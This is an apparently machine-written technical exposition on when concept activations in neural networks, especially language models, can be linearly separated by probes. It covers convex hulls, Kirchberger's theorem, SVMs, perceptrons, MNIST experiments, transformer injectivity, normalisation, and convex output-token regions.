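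Small shifts of the four activations leave the sets inseparable, even if the midpoints no longer coincide. The diagonals of any convex quadrilateral cross, so only the weights in the certificate change. Adding a coordinate can make the sets separable. *Linear Separability*, a chapter of a university course, adds the product x₁x₂ as a third coordinate. The average of the concept activations becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0) and that of the rest activations (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so the old certificate no longer holds. The probe with w = (1, 1, −2) and b = −0.5 then classifies all four points correctly.

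### Kirchberger's theorem

A certificate never needs more than d + 2 activations, however large the sample. Its weights satisfy d + 2 linear equations, one for each coordinate and one for each of the two sums. If more than d + 2 weights are positive, there are more unknowns than equations, so we can change these weights together, in some fixed proportion, without violating any equation. Continuing until one of them reaches zero leaves a valid certificate with fewer activations. Repeating this step brings the number down to d + 2 or fewer.

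It follows that every inseparable sample contains an inseparable group of at most d + 2 activations. This is equivalent to Kirchberger's theorem, which states that if some hyperplane strictly separates the concept activations from the rest within every group of d + 2 or fewer, then a single hyperplane strictly separates the whole sample. *Kirchberger's Theorem for Complexes of Oriented Matroids* (Hochstättler, Keip and Knauer, 2021) illustrates the theorem with black and white sheep in a meadow. If a straight fence can separate the colours in every group of four sheep, one straight fence can separate them all. Kirchberger's 1902 proof was long and difficult, and the paper points to a shorter one that combines Farkas' lemma with Carathéodory's theorem, which limits how many points a weighted average needs.

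The exclusive-or example shows that four cannot be replaced by three in the plane, because a line can correctly separate any three corners of the square, but no line can separate all four.

The theorem also holds for infinite compact sets. Weak separation requires checking larger groups, and *How Hard is it to be a Star?* (2025) gives their size as 2d + 2. An example with d = 1 shows why groups of d + 2 are too small. Suppose two concept activations have the values 0 and 1, and two rest activations have the same values. Any three of the four can be weakly separated by a threshold at 0 or at 1, but all four cannot be weakly separated by any threshold.

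Testing separability by checking every group of d + 2 activations is impractical for all but tiny problems. The images of the digits 2 and 3 in Hajnal's training data are 12,089 points with 784 coordinates each, and they contain more than 10^1,200 groups of 786. For samples of d + 2 activations or fewer, which are common when d is several thousand, the theorem adds nothing, since the only group to check is the sample itself. The theorem is useful in practice because it guarantees that any inseparable sample contains an inseparable group of at most d + 2 activations, so a proof of inseparability can always be short.

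### The largest possible margin

When the hulls are disjoint, the largest possible margin of a separating hyperplane is half the distance between them. A hyperplane with margin ρ lies in the middle of a slab of width 2ρ with one hull on each side, and such a slab cannot be wider than the distance between the hulls. If a* in the concept hull and r* in the rest hull are a nearest pair of points, the hyperplane that perpendicularly bisects the segment between them has this largest margin.

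A hard-margin support vector machine finds this hyperplane by minimising ½‖w‖² subject to the inequalities of the linear program. At the solution, the nearest activations have scores of exactly 1 or −1, and their distance from the hyperplane is 1/‖w‖, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives. The shortest w therefore gives the largest margin. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) expresses the solution in terms of the shortest vector from the rest hull to the concept hull, v* = a* − r*. A separating hyperplane exists exactly when v* is not zero, and then

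w = 2v*/‖v*‖², with margin ½‖v*‖.

For the six points, v* = (2, 2), so w = (0.5, 0.5) and the margin is √2, or about 1.41, the same values as before.

Minimising the distance between the hulls over the weights λᵢ and μⱼ can therefore also show whether a separating hyperplane exists. If the minimum is positive, the minimising weights give the nearest points, and the margin is half the minimum. If it is zero, the weights form a certificate of failure. In the separable case, *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) shows that only activations at exactly the margin's distance from the hyperplane, called support vectors, can have positive weight.

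The nearest points of the hulls are often not activations themselves. Let the concept activations be (−2, 1) and (2, 1), and let (0, 0) be the only rest activation. The nearest point of the concept hull is (0, 1), halfway between the two concept activations, and the maximum-margin line is x₂ = 0.5. The code in *Linear Separability* instead bisects the segment between the nearest pair of data points, which it describes as an approximate maximum margin. With (2, 1) and (0, 0) as that pair, this method gives the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 2.5, which fails to separate the sample because (−2, 1) is on the same side as the rest activation.

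### Tests that can only succeed

Any linear probe that classifies the whole sample correctly proves that the sample is separable, whatever method produced the probe. Proving that a sample is not separable is harder, because a method can fail to find a hyperplane that exists.

| Method | On a separable sample | On an inseparable sample |
|---|---|---|
| linear program | finds w and b | proves that none exist |
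| hard-margin support vector machine | finds the w and b with the largest margin | has no solution |
| perceptron | stops after finitely many mistakes | never stops |
| soft-margin support vector machine | finds w and b, but they may misclassify some activations | finds w and b that misclassify some activations |

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, starts with w and b at zero and goes through the sample repeatedly. Whenever yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is zero or negative, it adds yᵢxᵢ to w and yᵢ to b. On the six points, with the concept activations first, it makes 11 updates and stops at w = (0, 3) and b = −5. The resulting line, x₂ = 5/3, separates the sample with a margin of only 1/3.

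When the perceptron visits the exclusive-or points in the order (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1), it ends its first pass with w = (−1, 0) and b = −1. In the second pass it misclassifies all four points and returns to the same values, so it repeats this cycle forever. Such a repetition proves that the sample is inseparable, but a run on thousands of high-dimensional activations may continue for a very long time without repeating.

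Albert Novikoff's 1962 theorem limits the number of mistakes the perceptron makes on separable data. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) states it for hyperplanes through the origin. The general case reduces to this one if we append a 1 to each activation and treat b as an extra weight, so that x̃ = (x, 1) and w̃ = (w, b). If M is the greatest length of any x̃ᵢ, and some nonzero w̃* satisfies yᵢ w̃*·x̃ᵢ ≥ γ‖w̃*‖ for every i, with γ > 0, then the perceptron makes at most (M/γ)² mistakes.

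The proof follows two quantities. Each mistake adds yᵢx̃ᵢ to w̃, which raises w̃·w̃* by at least γ‖w̃*‖. It also changes ‖w̃‖² by 2yᵢ w̃·x̃ᵢ + ‖x̃ᵢ‖². At a mistake the first of these terms is zero or negative, so the increase is at most M². After T mistakes,

Tγ‖w̃*‖ ≤ w̃·w̃* ≤ ‖w̃‖‖w̃*‖ ≤ √T M‖w̃*‖,

and dividing by √T γ‖w̃*‖ gives √T ≤ M/γ. For the six points, w̃* = (1, 1, −4) gives a bound of 189 mistakes.

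The bound cannot serve as a stopping rule, because γ is known only once a separating hyperplane is known. If the perceptron is still making mistakes after a million corrections, the sample may be either inseparable or separable with a small γ. Hajnal also notes that no number of completed steps justifies concluding that a sample is inseparable.

A soft-margin support vector machine always returns an answer. It minimises ½‖w‖² + C(ξ₁ + … + ξ_N), where ξᵢ is the hinge loss of activation i and C sets the penalty for falling short of the required score. If C is low, the solution may misclassify an activation even when the data are separable. For example, if two concept activations lie at 1 and 10 on a line and two rest activations lie at 0, a threshold of 0.5 separates them. But for any C between 0.2 and 2, the solution is w = C and b = −1, so the concept activation at 1 has a score of C − 1,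 and the probe misclassifies it whenever C is 1 or less.

The reason is geometric. Crisp and Burges (1999), in *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers*, and Bennett and Bredensteiner (2000), in *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers*, show that soft-margin machines work with reduced hulls, in which each activation's weight is capped. If the cap is 1/n for a set of n activations, the reduced hull is just their mean. Reduced hulls can be disjoint even when the full hulls overlap, which is why the machine finds a solution for inseparable data. According to *Optimization Over Zonotopes and Training Support Vector Machines*, as C grows without limit, the reduced hulls expand to the full hulls if the sample is separable, and otherwise expand until they touch. We therefore can't tell from an error on the sample at finite C whether the sample is separable.

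Logistic regression with a penalty on w has the same limitation, and so does a probe direction from a difference of means. Heidari and colleagues used one such direction per layer to study test prompts. The linear program would determine whether another w perfectly separates those prompts from real users' prompts.

### Exact tests on handwritten digits

Hajnal ran the linear program on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits used since the 1990s to compare classifiers. Published sources disagreed about whether MNIST was linearly separable. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a point in 784-dimensional space. These points are raw pixel values, not activations, but the test is the same.

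The first tests compared the digits two at a time, which gives 45 pairs. In the 60,000 training images, 38 pairs were separable and seven were not. Five of the seven were pairs among the digits 2, 3, 5 and 8, where only 2 and 5 were separable from each other. The other two were 4 and 9, and 7 and 9. The solver took between 6 and 14 seconds for each separable pair and between 15 and 25 seconds for each inseparable one. In the 10,000 test images, all 45 pairs were separable. Hajnal attributes this to the smaller sample, and small samples in many dimensions are indeed easy to separate, whatever their labels.

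Adding images can only enlarge the hulls, so it can make a separable pair inseparable but never the reverse. When Hajnal combined the training and test images, none of the 45 training results changed. For each of the 38 separable pairs, some hyperplane therefore classifies every training and test image correctly. A hyperplane fitted only to the training images may still misclassify some test images.

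The second set of tests checked whether a hyperplane could separate one digit from all nine others, which is closer to what a concept probe has to do. No digit could be separated this way in the training images, but every digit except 5, 8 and 9 could be in the test images.

Whether a concept is separable depends on the choice of rest set. In the training images, the digits 0, 1 and 6 can each be separated from any other single digit, but not from all the other digits at once. The same thing happens in the plane with one concept activation at (0, 0) and rest activations at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A line separates the origin from any one of the four, but their hull is a square that contains the origin. This can happen because the hull of a union contains points between the parts as well as the hulls of the parts themselves. Training a separate probe against each alternative, even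 with perfect results, therefore doesn't show that one hyperplane separates the concept from everything else.

### How far a concept is from separable

The linear program gives the same negative answer whether a single stray activation prevents separation or the sample is thoroughly mixed. The smallest number of errors that any hyperplane makes would measure the difference, but it is much harder to compute. Munteanu, Omlor and Phillips (2026), in *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, cite a result by Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra about distinguishing samples in which some half-space agrees with nearly all the labels from samples in which no half-space agrees with much more than half of them. Even this is NP-hard as the dimension grows, so no efficient method works in all cases unless P = NP.

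Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, count errors on one side only. They require a half-space to contain every concept activation and ask how many rest activations it must then admit. For a concept set A and a rest set R, with |A| the number of activations in A, their measure is

s(A, R) = 1 − (1/|A|) · min |R ∩ H|,

where the minimum is over all closed half-spaces H that contain A. It equals 1 exactly when the sample is separable. It is 0 when the best half-space admits as many rest activations as there are concept activations, and negative when it admits more. In the exclusive-or example, a half-space that contains both concept activations also contains (0.5, 0.5), and therefore at least one of the rest activations. One is enough, so s = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The best accuracy on these points is 0.75. Wei and colleagues prove that s never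 exceeds the best accuracy and equals it only for separable samples.

Swapping the two sets can change the result a lot. If the concept set A is the origin and the rest set R is the four surrounding points, any half-space that contains the origin also contains at least two of the four, so s(A, R) = 1 − 2/1 = −1. After the swap, any half-space that contains all four points also contains the origin, so s(R, A) = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The two directions correspond to different uses of a probe. A filter that must catch every harmful request needs a high s with harmful requests as A, because the half-space then contains all of them and the minimum is the smallest possible number of false alarms.

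Wei and colleagues also prove that s does not change under a linear map plus a constant shift, provided that the map sends different activations to different points. Every linear score on the new vectors is also a linear score on the old ones, and vice versa. Such a step inside a network therefore cannot change whether the concept is separable, so any gain in separability has to come from a nonlinear step.

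Wei and colleagues applied the measure to a Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them like tokens. They trained it on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes of 500, and tested each class against the other 199. Each of the model's 12 blocks contains a linear map that expands the vector at each position from 384 to 1,536 numbers, followed by GELU, a smooth nonlinear function applied to each number separately. They joined the vectors from all 50 positions into one, which gave 19,200 numbers per image before the linear map and 76,800 after it. Both are smaller than the number of images, so the dimension alone does not make every labelling separable.

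They did not solve the problem exactly. A gradient-based search looked for half-spaces that contain the whole class and kept the best one it found. The result is a lower bound on s, and a value of 1 proves that the class is separable. After 200 epochs of training, the search found a perfect probe for the following numbers of classes out of 200, averaged over five runs:

| Block | Before the linear map | After the linear map | After GELU |
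|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 177 |
| 2 | 72 | 173 | 177 |
| 3 | 171 | 177 | 177 |
| 4 to 12 | 177 | 177 | 177 |

Training made a large difference. In the untrained model, the search succeeded for about 65 classes after the first GELU and for 99 to 112 in later blocks.

The linear map cannot change which classes are separable, so the true number of separable classes is the same before and after it in every row. So in block 2, at least 173 classes were separable before the map, and the search missed at least 101 of them. The search may also have missed separable classes in block 1, so the jump from 7 to 177 could mean that GELU made many classes separable, or only that it made existing hyperplanes easier to find.

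For the remaining 23 classes, the best half-space the search found contained one to four images from other classes. These counts were the same after GELU in all 12 blocks, in all five runs and at both 20 and 200 epochs. Wei and colleagues caution that the search does not prove these errors are unavoidable. Identical images with different labels would explain the pattern, because they have the same activations at every layer and a single shared point makes two hulls meet. The half-spaces for the 23 classes contained 40 images from other classes in total, which matches 20 such pairs, and the model's training accuracy of 99.98% corresponds to about 20 errors. A search for duplicate images would test this explanation, and the linear program would determine whether each of the 23 classes is separable.

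## Whether a concept's activations form a finite, compact or open set

The tests on handwritten digits and Tiny ImageNet used finite samples. The concept set and the rest set can also consist of the activations of all possible inputs. The maximum input length and the precision of the model's arithmetic then affect which conditions of the separation theorem the two sets satisfy.

### Inputs of limited length

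A language model with a vocabulary of V tokens and a maximum length of K tokens accepts V + V² + … + V^K different inputs. If the same input always produces the same activations and the probe reads the last token, each input contributes one activation, so the concept set and the rest set are finite. Their convex hulls are therefore compact, and the result for labelled samples also applies here. Either some hyperplane separates the sets with a gap, or every hyperplane misclassifies at least one activation.

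Compactness does not determine which of these is the case, and it does not guarantee a gap of any particular size. A threshold can separate a concept activation at 10⁻⁹ from a rest activation at 0, but a rounding error of the same size can remove the gap. The linear program cannot determine which case holds either, because the sets are too large to list. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so it accepts more than 10^51 inputs of exactly ten tokens.

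Measured distances can give an upper limit on the gap, because it is no wider than the distance between any concept activation and any rest activation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token activations, from 100,000 prompts taken from Wikipedia, web text and computer code. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart halfway through the model and 0.620 apart at the last layer. If a concept applies to only one prompt of the closest pair at a layer, its gap at that layer is at most the distance between that pair.

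The increase with depth partly reflects longer activation vectors. Von Strauss (2025) found in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the smallest distances in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models grow with depth but stay roughly stable relative to the length of the layer's activations.

### Distinct activations and overlapping hulls

At full precision, neither study found two prompts with the same activation. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that this is the normal case for transformers, the architecture of most language models. In each transformer layer, attention gives each position a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions, and a small network then processes the result. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a finite maximum length and real-analytic components, meaning functions that equal their own power series near every point. It also assumes that training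 starts from random weights with a continuous distribution and takes finitely many gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, different prompts have different last-token activations with probability 1, a property called injectivity.

The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function h(θ) of the model's weights θ. Because h is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that make the two activations differ. If the prompts differ at an earlier token, for example, an attention step can copy that token's information to the last position. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different activations with probability 1. Training preserves this result because a gradient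 step does not map a region of positive volume to one of zero volume. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of sets with zero volume has zero volume, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

If every prompt either has the concept or lacks it, and the map from prompts to activations is injective, then the activations with the concept are disjoint from those without it. A perfect probe requires the much stronger condition that the convex hulls of the two sets are disjoint. For example, the four exclusive-or points are distinct, but the hulls of the two same-label pairs cross. Separability also depends on the labels, unlike injectivity. Radon's theorem states that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose hulls meet. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have d = 4,096 dimensions, so any 4,098 of its prompts have some labelling that no hyperplane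 can reproduce.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. This is right for last-token activations, but a linear probe may still be unable to extract the information. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from one layer's activations at all positions. It goes through the positions in order, trying tokens from the vocabulary and keeping the one whose activation matches. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds on average. This search is highly nonlinear, so its success does not imply that a separating hyperplane exists for any particular concept.

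The two sets can also overlap. A language model computes the activation at a position only from the tokens up to that position, so two emails with the same first sentence have the same activation at the end of that sentence. If a spam probe reads this position and only one of the emails is spam, the same activation has both labels.

Disagreement between labellers has the same effect at any position. Suppose two people read the same email and only one marks it as spam. The email's activation then belongs to both sets, and this point, with weight 1 on each side, is a certificate that no perfect probe exists. A majority vote gives each email one label and makes the sets disjoint again, but it changes the concept from "spam" to "what most labellers call spam". A vote does not help if the label depends on something outside the text, such as whether the recipient signed up for the emails.

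### Activations on a sphere

Injectivity does not guarantee a separating hyperplane for a whole concept, but the normalisation steps in a transformer guarantee one for a single activation. Most language models normalise activations before each attention step and each feed-forward network. One method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of an activation's d coordinates from each coordinate, then divides by their standard deviation σ. In *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) describe the subtraction as a projection onto the hyperplane of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero, and the division as scaling the result to length √d. All outputs therefore lie on a sphere within that hyperplane. For example, (1, 2, 6) has mean 3 and σ = 2.16, so LayerNorm maps it to (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39), which has length √3.

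RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, so its outputs lie on the sphere of radius √d in the full space. According to Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, it has become the standard method. Both methods then multiply each coordinate by a learned number γᵢ, and LayerNorm also adds a learned number to each. As *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves, the outputs then lie on an ellipsoid. For RMSNorm, this ellipsoid consists of the points z with

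(z₁/γ₁)² + … + (z_d/γ_d)² = d.

If no γᵢ is zero, this stretching does not change which sets a hyperplane can separate, so it is enough to consider the sphere.

Let a and r be different points on the sphere of radius √d. Then ‖a − r‖² = 2d − 2a·r, which gives

a·r = d − ½‖a − r‖².

With w = a, the activation a has the value d and every other activation has a smaller value. If there are finitely many other activations and the nearest is at distance m from a, any threshold c between d − m²/2 and d separates a from all of them, and the gap has width m²/(2√d). For d = 4,096 and m = 1, the gap is only about 0.008 wide. If infinitely many activations come arbitrarily close to a, there is no gap, but the probe still classifies every activation correctly.

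Brody and colleagues showed that this matters for attention. Attention scores each position with a linear function of a vector called the position's key. A key in the interior of the hull of the other keys can never get the highest score. They trained a four-layer language model with d = 8 on Wikipedia. Every key could get the highest score with the scaling to a common length, but when they removed it, 32% to 51% of the keys in each layer could not. They expect the difference to matter less in larger models, because a point is less likely to fall inside the hull of the others when d is high.

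The guarantee does not extend to pairs of activations, because the four exclusive-or points also lie on a circle and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. A hyperplane cuts a sphere into two caps, so a perfect probe for a larger concept set exists only if some cap contains all of the concept set and none of the rest set.

Single activations can also be exceptions. Models add a small constant ε to σ² before taking the square root, to avoid division by zero. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) notes that the outputs therefore reach the sphere only in the limit ε → 0. Their length is √d·σ/√(σ² + ε), so an activation with nearly equal coordinates lies well inside the sphere, where the hull of the others may contain it.

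A larger exception is the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Researchers often fit probes to it, and its activations usually have different lengths. Zhang and colleagues study designs that rotate each activation instead of adding to it, which keeps its length constant from layer to layer. If the activations of all inputs start with the same length, they then stay on one sphere.

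Normalisation is not a linear map, so it can create or remove a separating hyperplane, for example one between true and false statements. If ε is negligible, LayerNorm sends x and 2x to the same point, so it removes any concept that shows only in the length of the activations.

### Inputs of unlimited length

If inputs have no maximum length, there are infinitely many of them, but they are countable, meaning they can be put in a numbered list. The concept set may then be infinite, so it may not be bounded or closed.

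In the usual transformer design with a fixed number of layers, the activations at each layer all lie within some ball, provided the information about token positions is bounded. The initial vectors are then bounded because they come from a finite vocabulary. Each layer adds a vector of limited length, because its inputs are normalised vectors, whose length has a fixed maximum. Attention takes weighted averages of linear functions of these inputs, and the layer's small network is continuous. Zhang and colleagues call the residual stream unbounded because very large activations can accumulate across layers, but a longer text cannot make the activations arbitrarily large when the number of layers is fixed.

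For bounded sets, a gap exists exactly when the hulls are still disjoint after the addition of all their limit points, because the enlarged hulls are compact. If the concept set and the rest set share a limit point, there is therefore no gap. Other grades of separation may still be possible, as three examples on a line show, where the shared limit point is 0:

| Concept set | Rest set | Best separation available |
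|---|---|---|
| 1/n for all n | −1/n for all n | strict, at c = 0 |
| 1/n for all n | 0 | perfect probe, at c = 0 |
| 1/n for even n | 1/n for odd n | none |

Attention tends to produce shared limit points. The weight of position i is e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(sⱼ) over all positions j that the attention step can read, where sⱼ is the score of position j. If all scores lie between −B and B, no weight among n positions exceeds e^(2B)/n, so a single token's influence shrinks as the text grows.

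Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) derived an early result of this kind in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. They compared a text of n tokens with the same text with its last token repeated once. If the effect of position information fades with distance, the last-token activations of the two texts become arbitrarily close as n grows. The last token is repeated so that both texts end in the same token, because the residual stream carries each token's own vector forward and could otherwise keep the activations apart. In Google's Gemma 7B, the difference between the activations for strings of ones was near the limit of the model's numerical precision at a length of about 50. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the activations well apart.

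A later result gives a rate and covers rotary position encoding, a common method in which position information need not fade. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, consider two texts of n tokens that differ in one token before the last. After L layers, the model's outputs at the last token differ by at most

C(ln n)^(L−1)/n,

where C depends only on the model. In the first layer, the changed token has a weight of order 1/j at position j, so it changes the activation there by an amount of order 1/j. The second layer averages these changes with weights of order 1/n. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n grows like ln n, the result is of order (ln n)/n. Each further layer contributes another factor of ln n. Qiao and colleagues also construct transformers that attain this rate, so no better general bound is possible.

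A concept therefore has no gap if, in arbitrarily long texts, whether it applies can depend on a single token before the last. "The text contains the word *password*" is such a concept, but it may still have a perfect probe. Suppose that one coordinate of the activation is the fraction of tokens that are "password", which attention can compute by weighting all positions equally. This fraction is 0 for texts without the word and k/n for texts of n tokens that contain it k times. The threshold c = 0 classifies every text correctly, but any higher threshold misses a single mention in a sufficiently long text. If the concept is instead "the word appears an odd number of times", no threshold on this coordinate classifies every text correctly.

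For deep models, the bound is almost uninformative for texts of realistic length. With 32 layers, (ln n)^31/n exceeds 10^29 at a million tokens and falls below 1 only at around 10^68 tokens. Attention can also remain selective in long texts. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the scores by a factor β and studies random keys spread evenly over a sphere in k dimensions. Attention changes from averaging to picking out individual keys when β is of the order of n^(2/(k−1)). For k = 128, this expression is only about 1.24 at a million tokens. A fixed model cannot raise β indefinitely, so its attention must eventually average as texts get longer, but perhaps only for texts much longer than any it will process.

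The results of experiments on shorter texts depend on which texts they compare. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) compares sequences with slightly extended versions of themselves in a six-layer transformer, at lengths from 128 to 16,384 tokens. With standard attention, the difference between their activations quickly approaches zero. Sparse attention can keep the activations distinct because it can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between prompts in GPT-2 Small rises with length and then levels off. This is compatible with the first finding, because their prompts came from real documents and code and typically differed in many tokens. Von Strauss measured distance relative to the number of differing tokens and found that it shrinks with length for the hardest pairs.

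### Rounding makes the sets finite again

Computers store each coordinate with a limited number of bits. With 16 bits per coordinate, there are at most 2^(16d) possible activations, however long the texts are. The concept set and the rest set are therefore finite, so again either there is a gap between them that a hyperplane can pass through, or no perfect probe exists.

However, the two sets may no longer be disjoint. If there are more texts than possible activations, at least two texts must share an activation, and no probe can separate a concept that applies to only one of the two. Llama-3.1-8B has 2^65,536 possible activations, or about 10^19,728. There are more possible texts of 3,900 tokens than that, and this length is well within the model's limit. This does not contradict the injectivity theorem, which assumes exact real numbers.

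Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) use a similar count in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* If activations lie within a radius r and the model cannot detect differences smaller than ε, it can distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) prompts of m tokens. In a related result, Qiao and colleagues prove that no model with fixed precision can correctly evaluate 1 + 1 + … + 1 for every length of sum, even if it writes out intermediate steps.

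Rounding every coordinate to the nearest multiple of δ moves an activation by at most √d·δ/2. If w has length 1, w·x changes by at most the same amount, so the separation survives if the gap is wider than √d·δ. Von Strauss proves that rounding similarly preserves injectivity if the closest two activations are more than √d·δ apart. In the experiments, rounding activations to 8 bits gave no two prompts the same activation, but rounding to 4 bits gave a small number of pairs the same activation, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues instead rounded the models' weights to 4 bits and found no such pairs. Rounding the weights changes the function the model computes, but it does not force the activations onto a coarse grid.

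### Gaussian clouds and open regions

Researchers often simplify a concept's activations to a Gaussian cloud, a normal distribution in d dimensions with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. If Σ has an inverse, the density is proportional to

exp(−½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)),

which is positive at every point x. The support of the distribution, which is the smallest closed set with probability 1, is therefore the whole space. If the concept and the rest each form such a cloud, both regions are the whole space. They are convex, open and closed, but they are not disjoint, so no hyperplane separates them even weakly.

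A hyperplane may still make very few errors. If the two clouds are equally common and have the same Σ, the lowest possible error rate is Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and

Δ² = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

for means μ₁ and μ₀. With Δ = 6, the rate is 0.13%. The best hyperplane then has a 76% chance of classifying 200 random activations without error, but less than one chance in 700,000 of doing so for 10,000.

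The result changes if Σ has no inverse. Each cloud then lies in a flat subspace, such as a plane in three dimensions. If the two clouds have the same Σ but lie in different parallel subspaces, a hyperplane separates them with a gap.

A fixed model's activations are bounded, so they never fill the whole space as a Gaussian does. Two Gaussians are inseparable only because of their far tails, and a few thousand activations provide little information about those tails. A good Gaussian fit to a sample therefore doesn't show that the model's actual concept set and rest set are inseparable.

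The versions of the separation theorem for open sets never apply directly to a model's activations. A nonempty open set contains a ball and therefore uncountably many points, but a model produces only countably many activations, even with no limit on text length. Open sets become relevant when a probe must tolerate small changes to the activations. To allow for changes smaller than ρ, we can replace each activation with the open ball of radius ρ around it, which makes the convex hulls of the enlarged sets open. If the original sets are finite, the enlarged hulls are disjoint exactly when the original hulls are at least 2ρ apart, so a probe with this tolerance exists exactly when some hyperplane separates the original sets with a margin of at least ρ.

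## Convex concept regions at the output layer

The final step of a language model divides activation space into regions, one for each token in the vocabulary. A token's region consists of the activations for which the model gives that token the highest probability. These regions are open and convex whatever the model has learned, so by the separation theorem, a hyperplane separates any two of them.

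### The region of a token

For each token t, the model stores an output vector u_t of d numbers and, in some models, a bias b_t. It takes the activation x from the last layer and computes a score for every token, called a logit:

z_t = u_t·x + b_t.

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each e^(z_t) by the sum of all of them. This keeps the logits in the same order, so token t is the top prediction exactly when

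(u_t − u_s)·x + b_t − b_s > 0 for every other token s.

Each of these inequalities describes an open half-space. With V tokens, the region of t is the intersection of V − 1 of them, so it is convex and open. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) proves convexity for any classifier that ends in a linear layer and a softmax.

The definition also gives the separating hyperplane, so no probe has to be fitted. For two tokens t and s, the probe with w = u_t − u_s and b = b_t − b_s has positive scores throughout the region of t and negative scores throughout the region of s. This is the strict separation that the theorem guarantees for two disjoint open convex sets.

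The concept here is a fact about the model's output, such as "the top prediction is *Paris*". Whether *Paris* is the correct next word is a different concept. The model makes mistakes, so activations for which *Paris* is correct can lie in other tokens' regions.

### Shared boundaries and cones

Two neighbouring regions share a piece of boundary where their logits are equal and larger than all others. Both regions contain activations arbitrarily close to this boundary, so there is no gap between them.

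Most current language models have no output biases (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026, *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*). In such a model, even regions that are not neighbours have no gap between them. Multiplying x by any positive number scales every logit by that number and leaves their order unchanged, so a region that contains x contains the whole ray from the origin through x. Every region is therefore a cone with its tip at the origin, and any two nonempty regions come arbitrarily close to each other there.

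Normalisation keeps most activations away from the origin, which can restore a gap between regions. Suppose d = 2 and four tokens have the output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each region is a quarter of the plane, centred on its output vector. The regions of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) meet at the origin. But on the circle of radius 1, x₁ exceeds 1/√2 in the first region and is below −1/√2 in the second, which leaves a gap of width √2. Neighbouring regions still have no gap on the circle, because they share a boundary point there.

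If the model accepts only finitely many inputs, the activations it produces in any two regions have a gap between them, though possibly a very narrow one.

### One token against all the others

A concept probe usually has to separate a concept from everything else. A hyperplane can do this for a token region only if the region is a half-space, and so has a single neighbour. A typical region has neighbours on several sides, so no hyperplane can separate it from the rest of the space.

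Three tokens in the plane are enough to make this fail. Let their output vectors be (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), with no biases. The regions are then three sectors of 120 degrees. The first contains the activation (1, 0). The activation (1, 2) belongs to the second token, whose logit there is 1.23 against 1 for the first, and (1, −2) belongs to the third token by symmetry. But

½(1, 2) + ½(1, −2) = (1, 0),

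so a point of the first region lies in the hull of the other two, and no line separates the first region from the rest. For any two of the three sectors, by contrast, the line along their shared boundary separates them.

In two dimensions, a line can separate the first sector if the activations are restricted to a circle. On the circle of radius 1, the sector is an arc, and the line x₁ = 1/2 cuts it off. In three dimensions, restricting the activations to a sphere need not make a region separable by a plane. Suppose that six tokens have output vectors of length 1 along the positive and negative axes. On the unit sphere, the region of (1, 0, 0) is a patch with four corners, like the face of an inflated cube, while a plane can cut off only a round cap. The patch contains the four activations (0.6, ±0.57, ±0.57), which average to (0.6, 0, 0). The activations (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0)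 belong to other tokens and have the same average, so no plane can separate them from those four.

The intersection of two convex sets is convex, so joining convex concepts with "and" gives a convex concept. "Or" corresponds to a union and "not" to a complement, which need not be convex. For example, the half-planes x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0 intersect in a quadrant, which is convex. Their union covers three quadrants, and its convex hull is the whole plane, so no line separates "either feature" from its negation. The complement of the intersection also covers three quadrants, so no line separates "both features" from its negation, even though "both features" is convex.

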